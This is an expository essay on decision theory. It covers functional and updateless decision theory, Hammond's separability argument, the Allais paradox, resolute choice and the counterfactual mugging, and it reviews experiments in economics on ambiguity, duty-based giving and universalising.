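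A result can depend on more than the decision even when everyone who has made that decision has had the same result. Yudkowsky imagines a vaccine that makes people with one genotype ill for a month and people with another ill for a day. If only the first group has ever taken it, everyone on record as taking it will have been ill for a month, but how long someone is ill still depends on their genes as well as their decision.

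Yudkowsky then describes an agent called Gloria, who knows what result goes with each decision and makes the decision with the best result. No agent can do better than Gloria on decision-determined problems, but that follows almost immediately from how he defines her, and a causal agent is unbeatable on action-determined problems for much the same reason. The argument therefore depends on which problems a good decision rule should handle. Yudkowsky prefers the wider, decision-determined class because people do treat each other according to what they expect. A driver may decide whether to rescue a stranger by judging from the stranger's face whether he will pay afterwards. If the driver can judge this even slightly, the problem is no longer action-determined.

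Outside both classes, it becomes unclear what choosing well means. Suppose a mind-reader offers people a blue box or a red one, and puts a million dollars in the blue box only for those who choose alphabetically. One person takes the blue box because B comes before R and finds a million dollars, while another takes it after calculating and finds nothing. They did the same thing and got different results, so P(o if a) has no single value for "take the blue box". We could include the method in the action, but someone who is already calculating can't make the mind-reader treat them as someone who isn't. Either the alphabetical chooser chose better, which is hard to believe of a rule that does badly almost everywhere else, or a person can choose well and still get a worse result than someone who chose badly.

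Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory can win in every possible world, and claim only that functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals on fair problems. They haven't managed to define "fair" precisely, though. If someone punishes everyone who acts the same way as a copy of a functional agent, the payoffs depend only on what people do, but the functional agent always loses.

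Others reject judging a choice by how well people who make it tend to do. *On Functional Decision Theory* considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. It argues that the rational choice is still to take both, because that guarantees an extra $1,000, even though almost everyone who takes only one ends up with $1 million.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist can compromise by saying that it is rational to train yourself to take one box, though taking one box is still irrational when the time comes. The training happens before the prediction, so it causes the predictor to fill the box. Yudkowsky points out that a causal agent would have no such reason to train itself to give up gum, which suggests that the two cases differ even by causal standards. But the compromise does not help someone who hears about the boxes only after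 the predictor has left.

### What if everyone did this?

A functional agent's reasoning can sound like asking, "What if everyone did that?" Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten do. If everyone knows that the whole group follows the causal theory, nobody votes unless they already expect the other nine to. Functional agents vote because each knows that the others are reasoning in the same way and will reach the same conclusion, so the choice is between everyone voting and nobody voting.

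Some people call the rule of asking "what if everyone did this?" consequentialist, since it compares how well things would turn out. Others call it Kantian, after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could will everyone to follow, though Kant didn't mean that they should add up the benefits. The formula for the rule replaces P(o if a) with P(o if everyone does a) and then takes the argmax as usual.

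This rule differs from functional decision theory when the other nine voters are strangers who don't reason alike. Suppose each has an independent 40% chance of voting. The chance that all nine vote is about 0.026%, so a vote is worth about $262 and costs $1,000. An agent following functional decision theory stays at home. Someone who asks what would happen if everyone voted gets the same answer as before, a million dollars each, and pays the $1,000. They would do the same even if they knew that one of the nine was in hospital and couldn't vote.

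So universalising doesn't count as weighing consequences in the formula's sense. The universaliser does make a forecast, and would stay at home on learning that there was no prize, but the forecast is of what would follow if all ten people voted, and the universaliser has only one vote. A functional agent also imagines things that won't happen when it considers the options it rejects. But it expects the scenario it imagined for the option it takes to come true, and it does if the agent has judged the other voters correctly. The universaliser makes the same choice even when they know in advance that the others won't all vote.

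Many people may weigh the results they expect but also give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Economists have run experiments to find out how common this is.

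## May a choice depend on possibilities that are already closed off?

Someone who asks what would happen if everyone voted gives weight to something that isn't going to happen. People also give weight to things that could have happened but no longer can. For example, a child who loses a coin toss may accept the result because they could have won.

Economists study such cases with decision trees. A tree starts at one point and branches over time at points called nodes. At choice nodes the agent chooses which branch to follow, and at the other nodes chance determines the branch. Each path ends in an outcome. A plan specifies an action at every choice node the agent might reach. The part of the tree ahead of a node is itself a tree, called a subtree.

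In this field, "consequentialism" often has a narrower meaning than the one used for the formula. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, use it for the principle that a choice depends only on what could still happen. "Separability" is a less confusing name for this principle.

### Soup, fish or pie

In 1988 Peter Hammond showed that a few conditions on choices in trees lead to expected utility. Hammond reviews the argument in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*. A diner can illustrate the four main conditions:

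- Only reachable consequences matter. One restaurant prints soup, fish and pie on a menu. In another, the waiter first asks whether the diner wants soup and, if not, offers fish or pie. The diner can get the same three dishes in both, and so should end up with the same one.
- Choices agree with those in the subtree taken alone. A diner who has turned down the soup should choose between fish and pie as if the waiter had never offered anything else.
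- All finite trees are allowed. The diner's rule must name at least one acceptable choice at every choice node of every finite tree, however odd the restaurant.
- Small changes in probability do not cause jumps. If fish is acceptable when the chance of food poisoning is 1.1%, 1.01%, 1.001% and so on, it is also acceptable at 1%.

The second condition is separability. Hammond calls the first condition consequentialism and the second consistency, but many later writers call the second consequentialism.

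The first three conditions rule out circular preferences. Suppose the diner prefers soup to fish, fish to pie, and pie to soup. A waiter first offers fish and, if the diner refuses, offers a choice of soup or pie. The diner would then take pie, and so never ends up with soup. All three dishes are available, as they are on the printed menu, so by the first condition the diner can't choose soup from the menu either. Offering the dishes in other orders rules out fish and pie in the same way. That leaves nothing to choose, which the third condition forbids. Hammond proves that the diner must have an ordering, a complete ranking without circles.

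The diner prefers fish to pie, but now there is a 30% chance that the kitchen is closed and everyone gets a sandwich. If the diner learns that the kitchen is open before choosing, separability requires them to choose fish. Another restaurant takes orders in advance and offers "fish if the kitchen is open, otherwise a sandwich" or "pie if the kitchen is open, otherwise a sandwich". The same two gambles were available at the first restaurant, so the diner must order fish here too. The argument works for any chance above zero that the kitchen is open, and for anything in place of the sandwich. So the diner obeys Independence, the axiom that Gary broke when he refused a risky trip but accepted a ticket that might send him on it.

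With the fourth condition, the diner must also have a utility function and maximise its expected value. Hammond extends the argument to trees where the agent starts without probabilities. With two further assumptions, he derives the agent's credences and shows that the agent revises them by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence.

The trees can't include branches with a probability of zero. If the kitchen were certain to be closed, ordering fish and ordering pie would both lead to a sandwich, so both would be acceptable. Separability would then require both to be acceptable when the kitchen was open. The same would be true of any two dishes, so the diner would have to be indifferent between everything.

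Hammond thinks these arguments show that people with other theories need to explain how to make a series of decisions, not just a single one. He doesn't think the arguments really justify maximising expected utility.

### A million for certain

The best-known challenge to Independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, sets out the four gambles like this:

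| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. No utilities for the three amounts can produce both preferences. The first two gambles have the same last column, so we can ignore it. Preferring Gamble 1 then means that

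0.11 × U($1 million) > 0.10 × U($5 million) + 0.01 × U($0)

The last two gambles also share a last column. Without it, preferring Gamble 4 means that the left side is *smaller* than the right.

We can turn the gambles into decision trees by resolving the 89% chance first. The person has an 89% chance of getting $1 million in the first tree and of getting nothing in the second. Otherwise they reach a choice node, where they can take $1 million for certain or a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. This choice is the same in both trees, so separability requires choosing the same option each time. But someone who plans according to the common preferences, and keeps to the plan, takes the certain million in the first tree and the gamble in the second, even though the trees differ only in what they would have won on a branch that has already closed.

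Leonard Savage reported the common preferences himself, then decided he had made a mistake. He compared it to buying a car for $2,134.56 and adding a radio for $93.85 because the radio seems cheap next to the car. A buyer who already owned the car might never pay that much for a radio. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, uses this example to restate his theorem in terms of regret. By a regrettable consequence he means the result of a mistake the agent could have spotted beforehand, not of bad luck. He shows that an agent who follows its preferences will avoid such mistakes in every finite tree only if those preferences obey Independence.

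Gustafsson argues that the common preferences can cost people money. In a version of his argument with a one-dollar price, someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, you hold Gamble 2 and can pay a dollar to swap it for Gamble 1. If it lands tails, you hold Gamble 3 and can pay a dollar to swap it for Gamble 4. If you have the common preferences and each swap is worth at least a dollar to you, you will pay either way.

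| | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always swap | 5% | 50% | 45% | $1 |
| Never swap | 5% | 50% | 45% | $0 |

You have paid a dollar for the chances you already had. A taste for safety can hardly justify the payment, because the risks are identical. Even the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends the common preferences, accepts a principle that implies never swapping is better. But Gustafsson assumes that at each choice, people follow whichever available plan they prefer at that point. Someone who decided before the toss never to swap, and stuck to it, would save the dollar.

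### The second toss

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends people who take closed-off possibilities into account. In his example, a mother has one treat that she can't divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind who gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. She tosses the coin, and Abigail wins.

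Benjamin then points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. Both options are still open, he argues, so she should toss again. If he had won, he would have taken the treat. Separability supports his argument, which he could repeat if he lost again. His mother tells him that he has had his chance and gives the treat to Abigail.

Machina thinks the mother is reasonable. If someone's preferences break Independence, a risk they have already run can still matter to them, even though it came to nothing. They have borne that risk, and it can affect what they choose next, just as having fish for lunch can affect what someone chooses for dinner. The same reasoning could help someone with the common Allais preferences. In the first tree, anyone who reaches the choice node has just had an 89% chance of winning a million dollars and not won. If that chance still matters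 to them, they can want at the node what they wanted when they made the plan.

The problem with a second toss, according to Bradley and Stefánsson, is that it makes the children's chances unequal. If the mother tosses again whenever Abigail wins, Benjamin's overall chance of the treat is 75% and Abigail's is 25%. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that chances have value in themselves, and that a 50% chance of the treat is worth more than half as much as the treat itself. Giving each child a 50% chance is then worth more than giving one child the treat for certain, which is why the mother wanted to toss a coin.

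Bradley and Stefánsson also discuss a harder case. Suppose the mother can either give the whole treat to a third child, or toss a coin between Abigail and Benjamin and lose a few crumbs. She prefers the toss because it is fairer, but once the coin has landed, giving the treat to the third child would save the crumbs. They think she should still give it to the winner, because otherwise she would destroy the benefit that the toss gave Abigail and Benjamin. This seems right, since if she was always going to change her mind, neither of them ever had a chance.

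### Keeping to the plan

Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish *myopic*, *sophisticated* and *resolute* agents, who would play Gustafsson's game differently. Suppose all three have the common Allais preferences. Before the toss, they would all prefer never to swap, because that gives them the same chances and lets them keep the dollar. The myopic agent plans not to swap, but does so once it sees how the coin lands. The sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't count "never swap" as a real option. It might pay 50 cents beforehand to have both offers withdrawn. The resolute agent decides not to swap, sticks to that decision and pays nothing.

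The idea of resolute choice comes from the philosopher Edward McClennen, whose *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* appeared in 1990. Ihor's 2026 LessWrong essay, *On The Independence Axiom*, uses it to argue that people should give up Independence. He points out that agents obey Independence if they accept separability *and* carry out their plans. But carrying out their plans is enough to stop others from exploiting them, so they can drop separability and Independence without losing money. He compares Independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before they found consistent geometries without it.

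One reader replied with an argument of Gustafsson's. If a resolute agent still prefers to swap when the time comes to refuse, it is acting against its own preferences. If it no longer prefers to swap, its preferences have changed, so its success is no defence of the old ones. Ihor answered that the agent's preference was always about the whole course of events and never changed. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) similarly argues that if people value gambles in their own right, and not just for the outcomes they may lead to, then we can't show that their choices over time are irrational. Both replies seem to work, but they make the closed branches part of what the agent values, so the agent no longer judges a choice only by what the choice can still bring about.

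Ihor's main example of a resolute agent is a gambler whose stake grows by 50% or shrinks by 40% on each coin toss. If the gambler stakes everything each time, average wealth across many gamblers rises by 5% a round. But one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so almost every gambler who keeps playing is eventually ruined. Staking a quarter of one's wealth is much better, because a win and a loss then multiply it by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125. Ihor says that people should maximise this kind of long-run growth, and that doing so breaks Independence.

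Readers objected that someone who maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth would place the same bets and obey Independence. Ihor replied that the two rules differ when bets add fixed sums instead of multiplying wealth. Another reader pointed out that he hadn't shown a node where the gambler would want to depart from the plan. That objection seems decisive for this example, because someone who always stakes a quarter of their current wealth doesn't need to think about the tosses they might have won.

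Isaac Levi raised a different objection to Hammond's argument. He thought that people at the start of a tree can't yet choose what to do at later nodes, and can only predict it. When the waiter asks about soup, the diner can accept or refuse it, but can't yet choose between fish and pie. With the printed menu, the diner can immediately choose any one of the three. So two trees can contain the same reachable consequences but give the agent different options now, and someone who cares only about consequences need not choose alike in both. On this view, Hammond's first condition assumes a kind of control over their later choices that people may not have.

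Levi also denied that rational people need a complete ranking. Suppose someone can't decide whether a career in music is better or worse than one in law, and a $100 bonus for choosing law doesn't settle it. They would never choose law without the bonus if they could choose among music, law, and law with the bonus. But suppose they first turn down law with the bonus, then have to choose between music and plain law. They may well choose plain law, since they don't think music is better. They would then end up with an option they would have rejected from the full list. They could avoid this by refusing anything worse than what they have already turned down, but then their choice would depend on an option they no longer have.

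Another response keeps separability and includes the past in the outcome. The reader who cited Gustafsson against resolute agents also argued that people with the common Allais preferences expect to be especially disappointed if they get nothing from Gamble 2, because they were almost sure to get something. "Nothing, with that disappointment" is a different outcome from "nothing", so their preferences don't break Independence. Bradley and Stefánsson say that the mother can be described similarly, with each child's earlier chance included in the outcome. Ihor objects that if outcomes can include anything, no choices could break Independence. Perea's consequence structures are meant to solve this problem.

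A reader suggested testing the appeal to disappointment by giving the money to a charity and never telling the person choosing how much it received. One person who replied would still choose the certain million in the first pair and the chance of five million in the second. When the prizes were $10 and $50 for a friend, someone chose the riskier option in both pairs, which is consistent with Independence. These are only two answers to hypothetical questions, and nobody in the discussion knew of a proper experiment. But if most people answered the charity question as the first person did, disappointment alone couldn't explain the Allais preferences.

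### A hundred dollars for nothing

Vladimir Nesov described a more extreme case, the counterfactual mugging, in 2009. A reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid the $100 had it landed tails. She explains all this, tells you that the coin has landed tails, and asks for the $100.

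| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying is worth −$100, since no money will follow. Separability requires you to refuse, because the subtree after tails, taken alone, contains only a stranger's request for $100 with nothing offered in return.

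An *updateless* agent pays. It chooses a whole policy, using the credences it had before it made any observations, and then does what the policy says:

π* = argmax_π Σₒ P(o if π) × U(o)

This is the original formula with a policy, π, in place of a single action. After learning that the coin landed tails, the agent carries out the tails line of its policy, but it still includes the heads branch in the sum.

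In most trees this makes no difference. If a coin toss leads to one of two separate choices, the value of a policy is

0.5 × U(result of the choice after heads) + 0.5 × U(result of the choice after tails)

Each term depends on only one of the choices, so the agent gets the best total by making the best choice on each branch. But in the mugging, the payment after heads depends on what the agent *would* do after tails, so the agent can't maximize the two terms separately. Hammond's theorem doesn't cover this case, because in his trees the outcome at the end of a path depends only on the path.

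So an updateless agent and someone with the common Allais preferences can both break separability, but for different reasons. The Allais preferences don't fit any utility function for money. The updateless agent weights utilities by probabilities as usual, and breaks separability only because the predictor has linked the two branches.

In the 2026 exchange, Ihor supported dropping Independence by citing a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*. Garrabrant called expected utility maximisation "a mistake" and said that every argument for it that he knew assumes agents stop caring about possible worlds once an observation has ruled them out. One reader replied that an updateless agent still obeys Independence when it chooses between policies. The reader is right about the mugging, where $4,950 is an ordinary expected value. But Garrabrant's point is still a good objection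 to Hammond's argument. The diner had to order fish in advance only because they would choose fish once the kitchen was open, as if the sandwich had never been a possibility. An agent that still cares about closed branches doesn't have that reason to obey Independence, though it may have others.

If you could bind yourself to pay the predictor before she made her prediction, you should. Even a causal agent would agree, just as it agrees that it should train itself in advance to take one box. A reader made a similar point about the driver who rescues a stranger from the desert only if he expects the stranger to pay him afterwards. An agent that obeys separability won't pay once it is safely in town, so the driver leaves it behind. If it could, it would turn itself into an agent that keeps its promises. On this view, separability is unstable because agents that have it can expect to do better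 by getting rid of it.

The best opposing argument is that you may first hear about the game after the coin has landed tails, having had no earlier opportunity to bind yourself. Another reader argued that giving up separability then means choosing something that satisfies your preferences less than another option you have now. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it judges the policy by the credences it would have had before the toss. The argument for binding yourself shows only that you would be glad to have become such an agent in time, not that you should pay if you hadn't.

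Updateless agents don't have to pay everyone who tells this story. A fraud would always say that the coin landed tails. A policy of paying costs $100 each time with a fraud and gains $4,950 on average with a real predictor, so it is a good policy only if at least about 2% of the people who offer the game are real predictors.

### Odd and even cards

Economists have tested whether people obey separability or keep to their plans when the two conflict. The two conflict for people who dislike ambiguity, that is, not knowing the probabilities. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021) ran one such test with 157 people in Rotterdam, reported in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*.

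First, the participants bet on the colour of a card drawn from a bag of 100. They knew that 33 cards were red and the other 67 were blue or yellow, but not how many were of each colour. A winning bet paid €10. Many people in such experiments bet on red because they know its probability. No credences can explain a strict preference for red over both other colours, because blue and yellow together have a probability of 67%, so at least one of them has a probability of 33.5% or more, which is higher than red's 33%. The researchers used this bet and a second one, on pairs of colours, to identify participants who were averse to ambiguity.

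The second bag held 200 numbered cards. Among the 100 odd-numbered cards, 33 were red and 67 were blue or yellow, and the even-numbered cards had the same number of each colour. Participants chose one colour to bet on if the card drawn was odd and one if it was even. They could avoid the ambiguity by betting on blue for odd and yellow for even. If M of the odd-numbered cards were blue, then 67 − M of the even-numbered cards were yellow, so this bet had 67 winning cards whatever M was. Betting on red for both gave only 66.

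The researchers then told participants whether the card was odd or even and let them choose again. If it was odd, someone who had planned to bet on blue now had an unknown chance of winning, while red still had 33 cards out of 100. Keeping to the plan meant betting on blue, but separability required choosing as they had from the first bag, where people who disliked ambiguity had bet on red.

Of the 51 people who were averse to ambiguity, 47% changed their plan and 26% broke separability. The difference is clearer among the 22 who had avoided the ambiguity by betting on blue for one kind of card and yellow for the other. Seventeen of them switched to red, and only four kept to their plan. The people who switched were consequentialists in the narrow sense, because they looked only at what could still happen, but they weren't maximising expected utility. About two thirds of the 66 people who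 were neutral about ambiguity satisfied both principles.

The overall figures overstate how popular plans were. About 66% of all participants kept to their plans and 73% obeyed separability. But 43 people had planned to bet on red both times, which gave them 66 winning cards instead of 67. This choice breaks first-order stochastic dominance, the principle that people shouldn't choose a gamble if another gives them at least as high a chance of winning each prize or a better one, and a higher chance for some prizes. Someone who always bets on red never has to change the plan. Bleichrodt and colleagues think these people were taking a mental shortcut and didn't especially value consistency. If their choices don't count as keeping to a plan, the 66% falls to 39%.

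Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, had found a larger gap in Mannheim. They asked people to bet on a ball from an urn, and then to bet again on the assumption that the ball wasn't green. Of the 84 people they analysed, 77% obeyed separability but only 32% kept to their plans. Part of this gap comes from the design, since people choosing at random would have obeyed separability half the time and kept to their plans a quarter of the time. But among those who weren't neutral about ambiguity, 79% obeyed separability and only 12% kept to their plans, so chance alone doesn't explain the gap.

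Neither experiment shows which principle people *ought* to follow. In Rotterdam, having 67 winning cards rather than 66 was also worth only five cents, and the test of separability depended on people seeing the two bags as alike, although different participants had filled them.

The Rotterdam experiment also provides little evidence about resolute choice, because participants made their plans without knowing that they would get new information and choose again. Machina's mother knew before she tossed the coin that she would have to hand over the treat afterwards. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with people who know in advance that they will choose again, to see whether they resolve to keep to their plans or choose only plans they expect to carry out.

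## Can people's behaviour show whether they care only about consequences?

In the Rotterdam experiment, people bet on coloured cards, and nobody had a reason to think one colour more honourable than another. Someone who gives to a charity, by contrast, may do it because of what the money will do, because they think people ought to give, or for both reasons, and we can't tell which from the size of the gift.

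Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, devised a test that can reveal some of these motives. Each participant writes down how much of a sum of money to give to a charity and seals the answer in an envelope. A wheel spin then determines whether the researchers open the envelope and carry out the decision or shred it unread. If they shred it, the charity gets an amount they fixed in advance. Participants know the odds before they write.

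People who care only about consequences should write the same number whatever the odds of the shredder, even though their decision is less likely to have any consequences when the shredder is more likely.

### Four francs or six

Suppose a participant has 20 francs and is deciding whether to give 4 or 6. If the researchers open the envelope, the money is split 16 and 4, or 14 and 6. If they shred it, the result is the same whichever amount the participant chose.

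The proof assumes that the donor can rank the possible splits and respects first-order stochastic dominance, the principle that the people who bet on red twice in Rotterdam broke. It comes from Chen and Schonger's *Supplementary Materials for Social preferences or sacred values?* (2022) and has two steps:

1. Suppose that at some chance of opening above zero, the donor likes writing 4 at least as much as writing 6. Then the donor must think that the 4-franc split is at least as good as the 6-franc split. Otherwise writing 6 would lead to something better if the envelope is opened and to the same thing if it isn't, so by dominance the donor would prefer to write 6.
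2. Now change the chance of opening to any other figure above zero. Writing 4 still leads to something at least as good if the envelope is opened, and to the same thing if it isn't. By dominance, the donor still likes writing 4 at least as much as writing 6.

This works for any two gifts, so a gift that is best at one chance is best at all of them. For someone who maximises expected utility, we can see this directly from the score of a gift:

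p × U(split if opened) + (1 − p) × U(result if shredded)

Here p is the chance of opening. The second part is the same for every gift, and multiplying the first part by a smaller p shrinks all the differences between gifts without changing their order.

If p is exactly zero, every gift leads to the same result, so a donor who cares only about consequences has no reason to write one number over another. Researchers therefore can't run the test with purely hypothetical questions.

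Chen and Schonger assume that people respect dominance, not that they maximise expected utility, because people often fail to do the latter. Someone can have the common Allais preferences and still respect dominance, so the proof covers them as long as each split counts as a definite outcome. But if donors are thinking of patients whom the money may or may not save, each gift is a gamble. People with the Allais preferences could then change their gift when the odds change, just as they chose differently in the two decision trees.

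### Why duty alone doesn't show up

A donor who cares only about duty and thinks that 6 francs is the right amount also writes the same number whatever the odds, because the shredder doesn't change what they decided to give. So does someone who puts duty first and uses consequences to choose among the gifts that duty allows. The treasurer who ruled out lying and then picked the best remaining plan would pass the test in this way.

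The number changes only for people who trade the two motives off against each other. Suppose that, judged by its consequences, the best gift is 2 francs, and that duty calls for 6. The donor loses points for missing each target, and chooses the gift d with the highest total:

−p(d − 2)² − (d − 6)²

Only the first term contains p, because the gift has consequences only if the researchers open the envelope, but the donor has chosen the gift either way. Setting the derivative to zero gives −2p(d − 2) − 2(d − 6) = 0, so the best gift is d = (2p + 6)/(p + 1).

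| Chance of opening | Consequences only | Duty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 25% | 2 | 6 | 5.2 |
| 1% | 2 | 6 | 5.96 |

As opening becomes less likely, the consequences matter less and the gift moves towards the amount duty requires. If duty had required only 1 franc, the gift would have fallen instead. If both motives had led to the same amount, it wouldn't have changed. A gift that changes with the odds is therefore evidence of mixed motives, while one that stays the same could come from someone who cares only about consequences, only about duty, or about both when they lead to the same amount.

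### The wheel in Zurich

The laboratory experiment took place in Zurich with 264 people aged 18 to 30. Most had 20 Swiss francs to divide between themselves and Doctors Without Borders. They watched a demonstration of the wheel and the shredder, and the researchers opened the shredder's bin to show that it really destroyed the paper. The chance that a participant's paper would be opened rather than shredded was 15/16 for some and 3/16 for others.

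These precautions matter because people also care what others think of them. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes an earlier experiment that used the dictator game, in which one person divides some money and the other has no say. Sometimes chance overruled the divider and gave the other person an amount close to zero. According to Chen and Schonger, the recipients were in the room but couldn't tell whether chance or the divider was responsible, and dividers gave *more* when their own decision was more likely to count. When it was less likely to count, a divider who gave little could pass that off as the result of chance. In Zurich, everyone could see the wheel, and the charity didn't know who the donors were.

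Shredding the envelopes also destroyed most of the data. The researchers opened only 71. In those, people gave an average of 38% of their money when opening was unlikely, about one and a half times the 25% they gave when it was likely.

The evidence is weak because there were so few envelopes. Using a regression, Chen and Schonger estimate that gifts fall by 17.6 percentage points as the chance of opening rises from 0 to 100%, but the 95% margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the range just includes zero. A comparison of medians showed a clearer difference (p = 0.04). In a 2013 draft, Chen and Schonger had reported gifts 50–85% larger when the chance of opening was low, so the size of the effect still seems very uncertain.

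In the much larger online experiment, Chen and Schonger recruited 902 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and let them split a 50-cent bonus with the Red Cross. The chance that a decision would count was 100%, about two thirds, one third, 5% or 1%. People gave 18% of the bonus when their decision was certain to count and 27% when it had a 1% chance. Chen and Schonger report a 33% increase, which they get by dividing the rise along their regression line (about 7 percentage points) by the average gift of 23%.

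This effect is statistically clearer than the one in Zurich, but it is small. The difference between the two extremes is about four and a half cents, and the odds explain less than 1% of the variation in gifts. In both experiments, each person saw only one set of odds, so the results suggest that some people in each group had mixed motives but don't show who they were or how many.

There is a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Chen and Schonger cite research showing that people were less likely to join a bone marrow register if members of their ethnic group were more likely to be called on to donate. But nobody assigned those odds at random, and people can still change their minds after joining.

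If the effect is real, it is a problem for a common method in experimental economics, in which researchers ask people to make many decisions and pay them for one chosen at random. Chen and Schonger point out that this makes each decision unlikely to count, which could make people look more generous than they are.

### An average gift of five francs

A concern for fairness could also make people change their gifts when the odds change. The mother in Machina's example would rather toss a coin than pick a child. This violates dominance, which requires her to be indifferent between all gambles whose outcomes she likes equally. The proof assumes dominance, so it doesn't cover her. It also doesn't cover donors who care about how much the charity gets *on average*.

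Suppose a donor wants the charity to get an average of 5 francs, and the charity gets nothing if the researchers shred the envelope. If the envelope has a 15/16 chance of being opened, the donor should write 5.33 francs. If the chance is 3/16, the donor should write 20, though even that gives the charity an average of only 3.75. The donor therefore writes a larger amount when the envelope is less likely to be opened, which is the same pattern that duty would produce.

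To separate the two, Chen and Schonger told half the participants that the charity would get the *whole* sum if their envelope was shredded. A fair donor, who wants the charity to get 5 francs on average, should write 4 if the chance of opening is 15/16. If it is 3/16, the charity would get an average of 16.25 francs from shredding alone, so the donor should write 0. In this group, the fair donor gives less as opening becomes less likely.

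| | Average gift when opening is likely | Average gift when opening is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Charity gets nothing if the envelope is shredded | 28% | 40% |
| Charity gets everything if the envelope is shredded | 20% | 34% |

Gifts rose in both groups, so this kind of fairness can't be the main explanation. The online experiment included the same comparison, and gifts again rose as decisions became less likely to count.

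### Generosity at a discount

People may also put less thought into a decision that probably won't count, and write down the first generous-sounding number that occurs to them. Chen and Schonger found that people in Zurich spent about the same time deciding at both odds, and that those who took longer didn't give noticeably more or less. This counts against the explanation, though people can think less carefully without deciding faster.

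The results in *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2025) may support it. In an online experiment with 1,195 people, hypothetical answers clustered more closely around an even split than answers about real money did, and the same happened in a second experiment with larger sums. Perhaps people fall back on an obvious answer when nothing is at stake, but they may also think duty requires an even split.

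Online, the researchers could see every decision, including those that didn't count. Chen and Schonger say that a strong wish to impress the researchers would make gifts vary less with the odds. That is true if the wish is so strong that the money hardly matters. But a moderate wish would work like the duty term in the formula, because a generous answer looks equally good at any odds and costs less on average when the decision is unlikely to count.

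The shredder solves this problem, but people still know what they decided. Someone who writes "10 francs" can feel generous even if the decision is shredded. When the decision has a 15/16 chance of being opened, this feeling costs an average of 9.38 francs, and at 3/16 it costs only 1.88. People who care only about consequences, including how they will feel about themselves, might therefore give more when shredding is more likely.

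Chen and Schonger distinguish self-image from duty because economists often model self-image as an investment that affects how people behave later, whereas a Kantian duty has no such purpose. But either motive would lead to the same numbers in the envelopes. Whether the donor's feelings count as a consequence depends on the consequence structure, which has to be fixed before the test. The results from Zurich are evidence that some people care about more than outcomes if the outcomes are only sums of money and other people's opinions, but not if they include the pleasure of having decided generously.

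### Selling a lemon

People who ask "what if everyone did this?" also care about something besides the results of their own act. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024), in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, tested for this kind of reasoning with 453 people in Toulouse. (A lemon is a product with a fault that the buyer doesn't know about.)

Only one of the two players chooses. In one of the twenty choices, that player starts with 200 points and the other with 190. The first player can leave the points as they are, or gain 10 and make the other player lose 90.

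Sometimes the researchers told people that they were the player who chooses. At other times they put people behind a *veil of ignorance*, telling them that they were equally likely to be either player and asking what they would do if they turned out to be the one who chooses.

The veil should make no difference to selfish people. Their decision takes effect only if they are the player who chooses, and in that case taking the 10 points is better for them. It also shouldn't matter to people who dislike being richer than the other player, because the gap would be the same with or without the veil. But behind the veil, people who universalise will consider that they would lose 90 points if they were the other player and the first player made the same choice. If they give this loss a weight of one quarter, it counts as 22.5 points, which is more than the 10 they could gain, so they leave things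 as they are.

In Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe's model, people behind the veil take the selfish option if

G − κL ≥ β(G + L)

G is the person's gain, L is the other player's loss, β is how much the person dislikes being further ahead, and κ is the weight they put on universalising. For people who know their role and don't think about the other role, the κL term drops out.

The veil made people less selfish. With the choice described in neutral terms, the same people took the selfish option 44% of the time when they knew their role and 29% of the time behind the veil. With the choice described as selling a faulty product to a buyer, the figures were 58% and 40%.

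These people always made the known-role choices first, so their choices may have changed for another reason, such as tiredness. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe therefore also compared different people who were seeing the choices for the first time. The difference was still 18 percentage points with the sale wording. With neutral wording, it shrank to 7 points, and the evidence for a difference was weak.

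The estimate of κ is about 0.26 with neutral wording and 0.23 with the sale wording, so the average person gives some weight to universalising but more to their actual payoff. People varied a good deal, and with either wording the data fit a division into two types. Slightly more than half mainly disliked being further ahead, and the rest didn't clearly mind that but universalised more.

The comparison can miss people who universalise consistently, a limitation much like that of the shredding test. Chance assigned the roles in both conditions, so these people could have thought about the other role even without the veil. They would then have refused the 10 points both times and shown no change. A difference appears only if people universalise more when the instructions remind them to.

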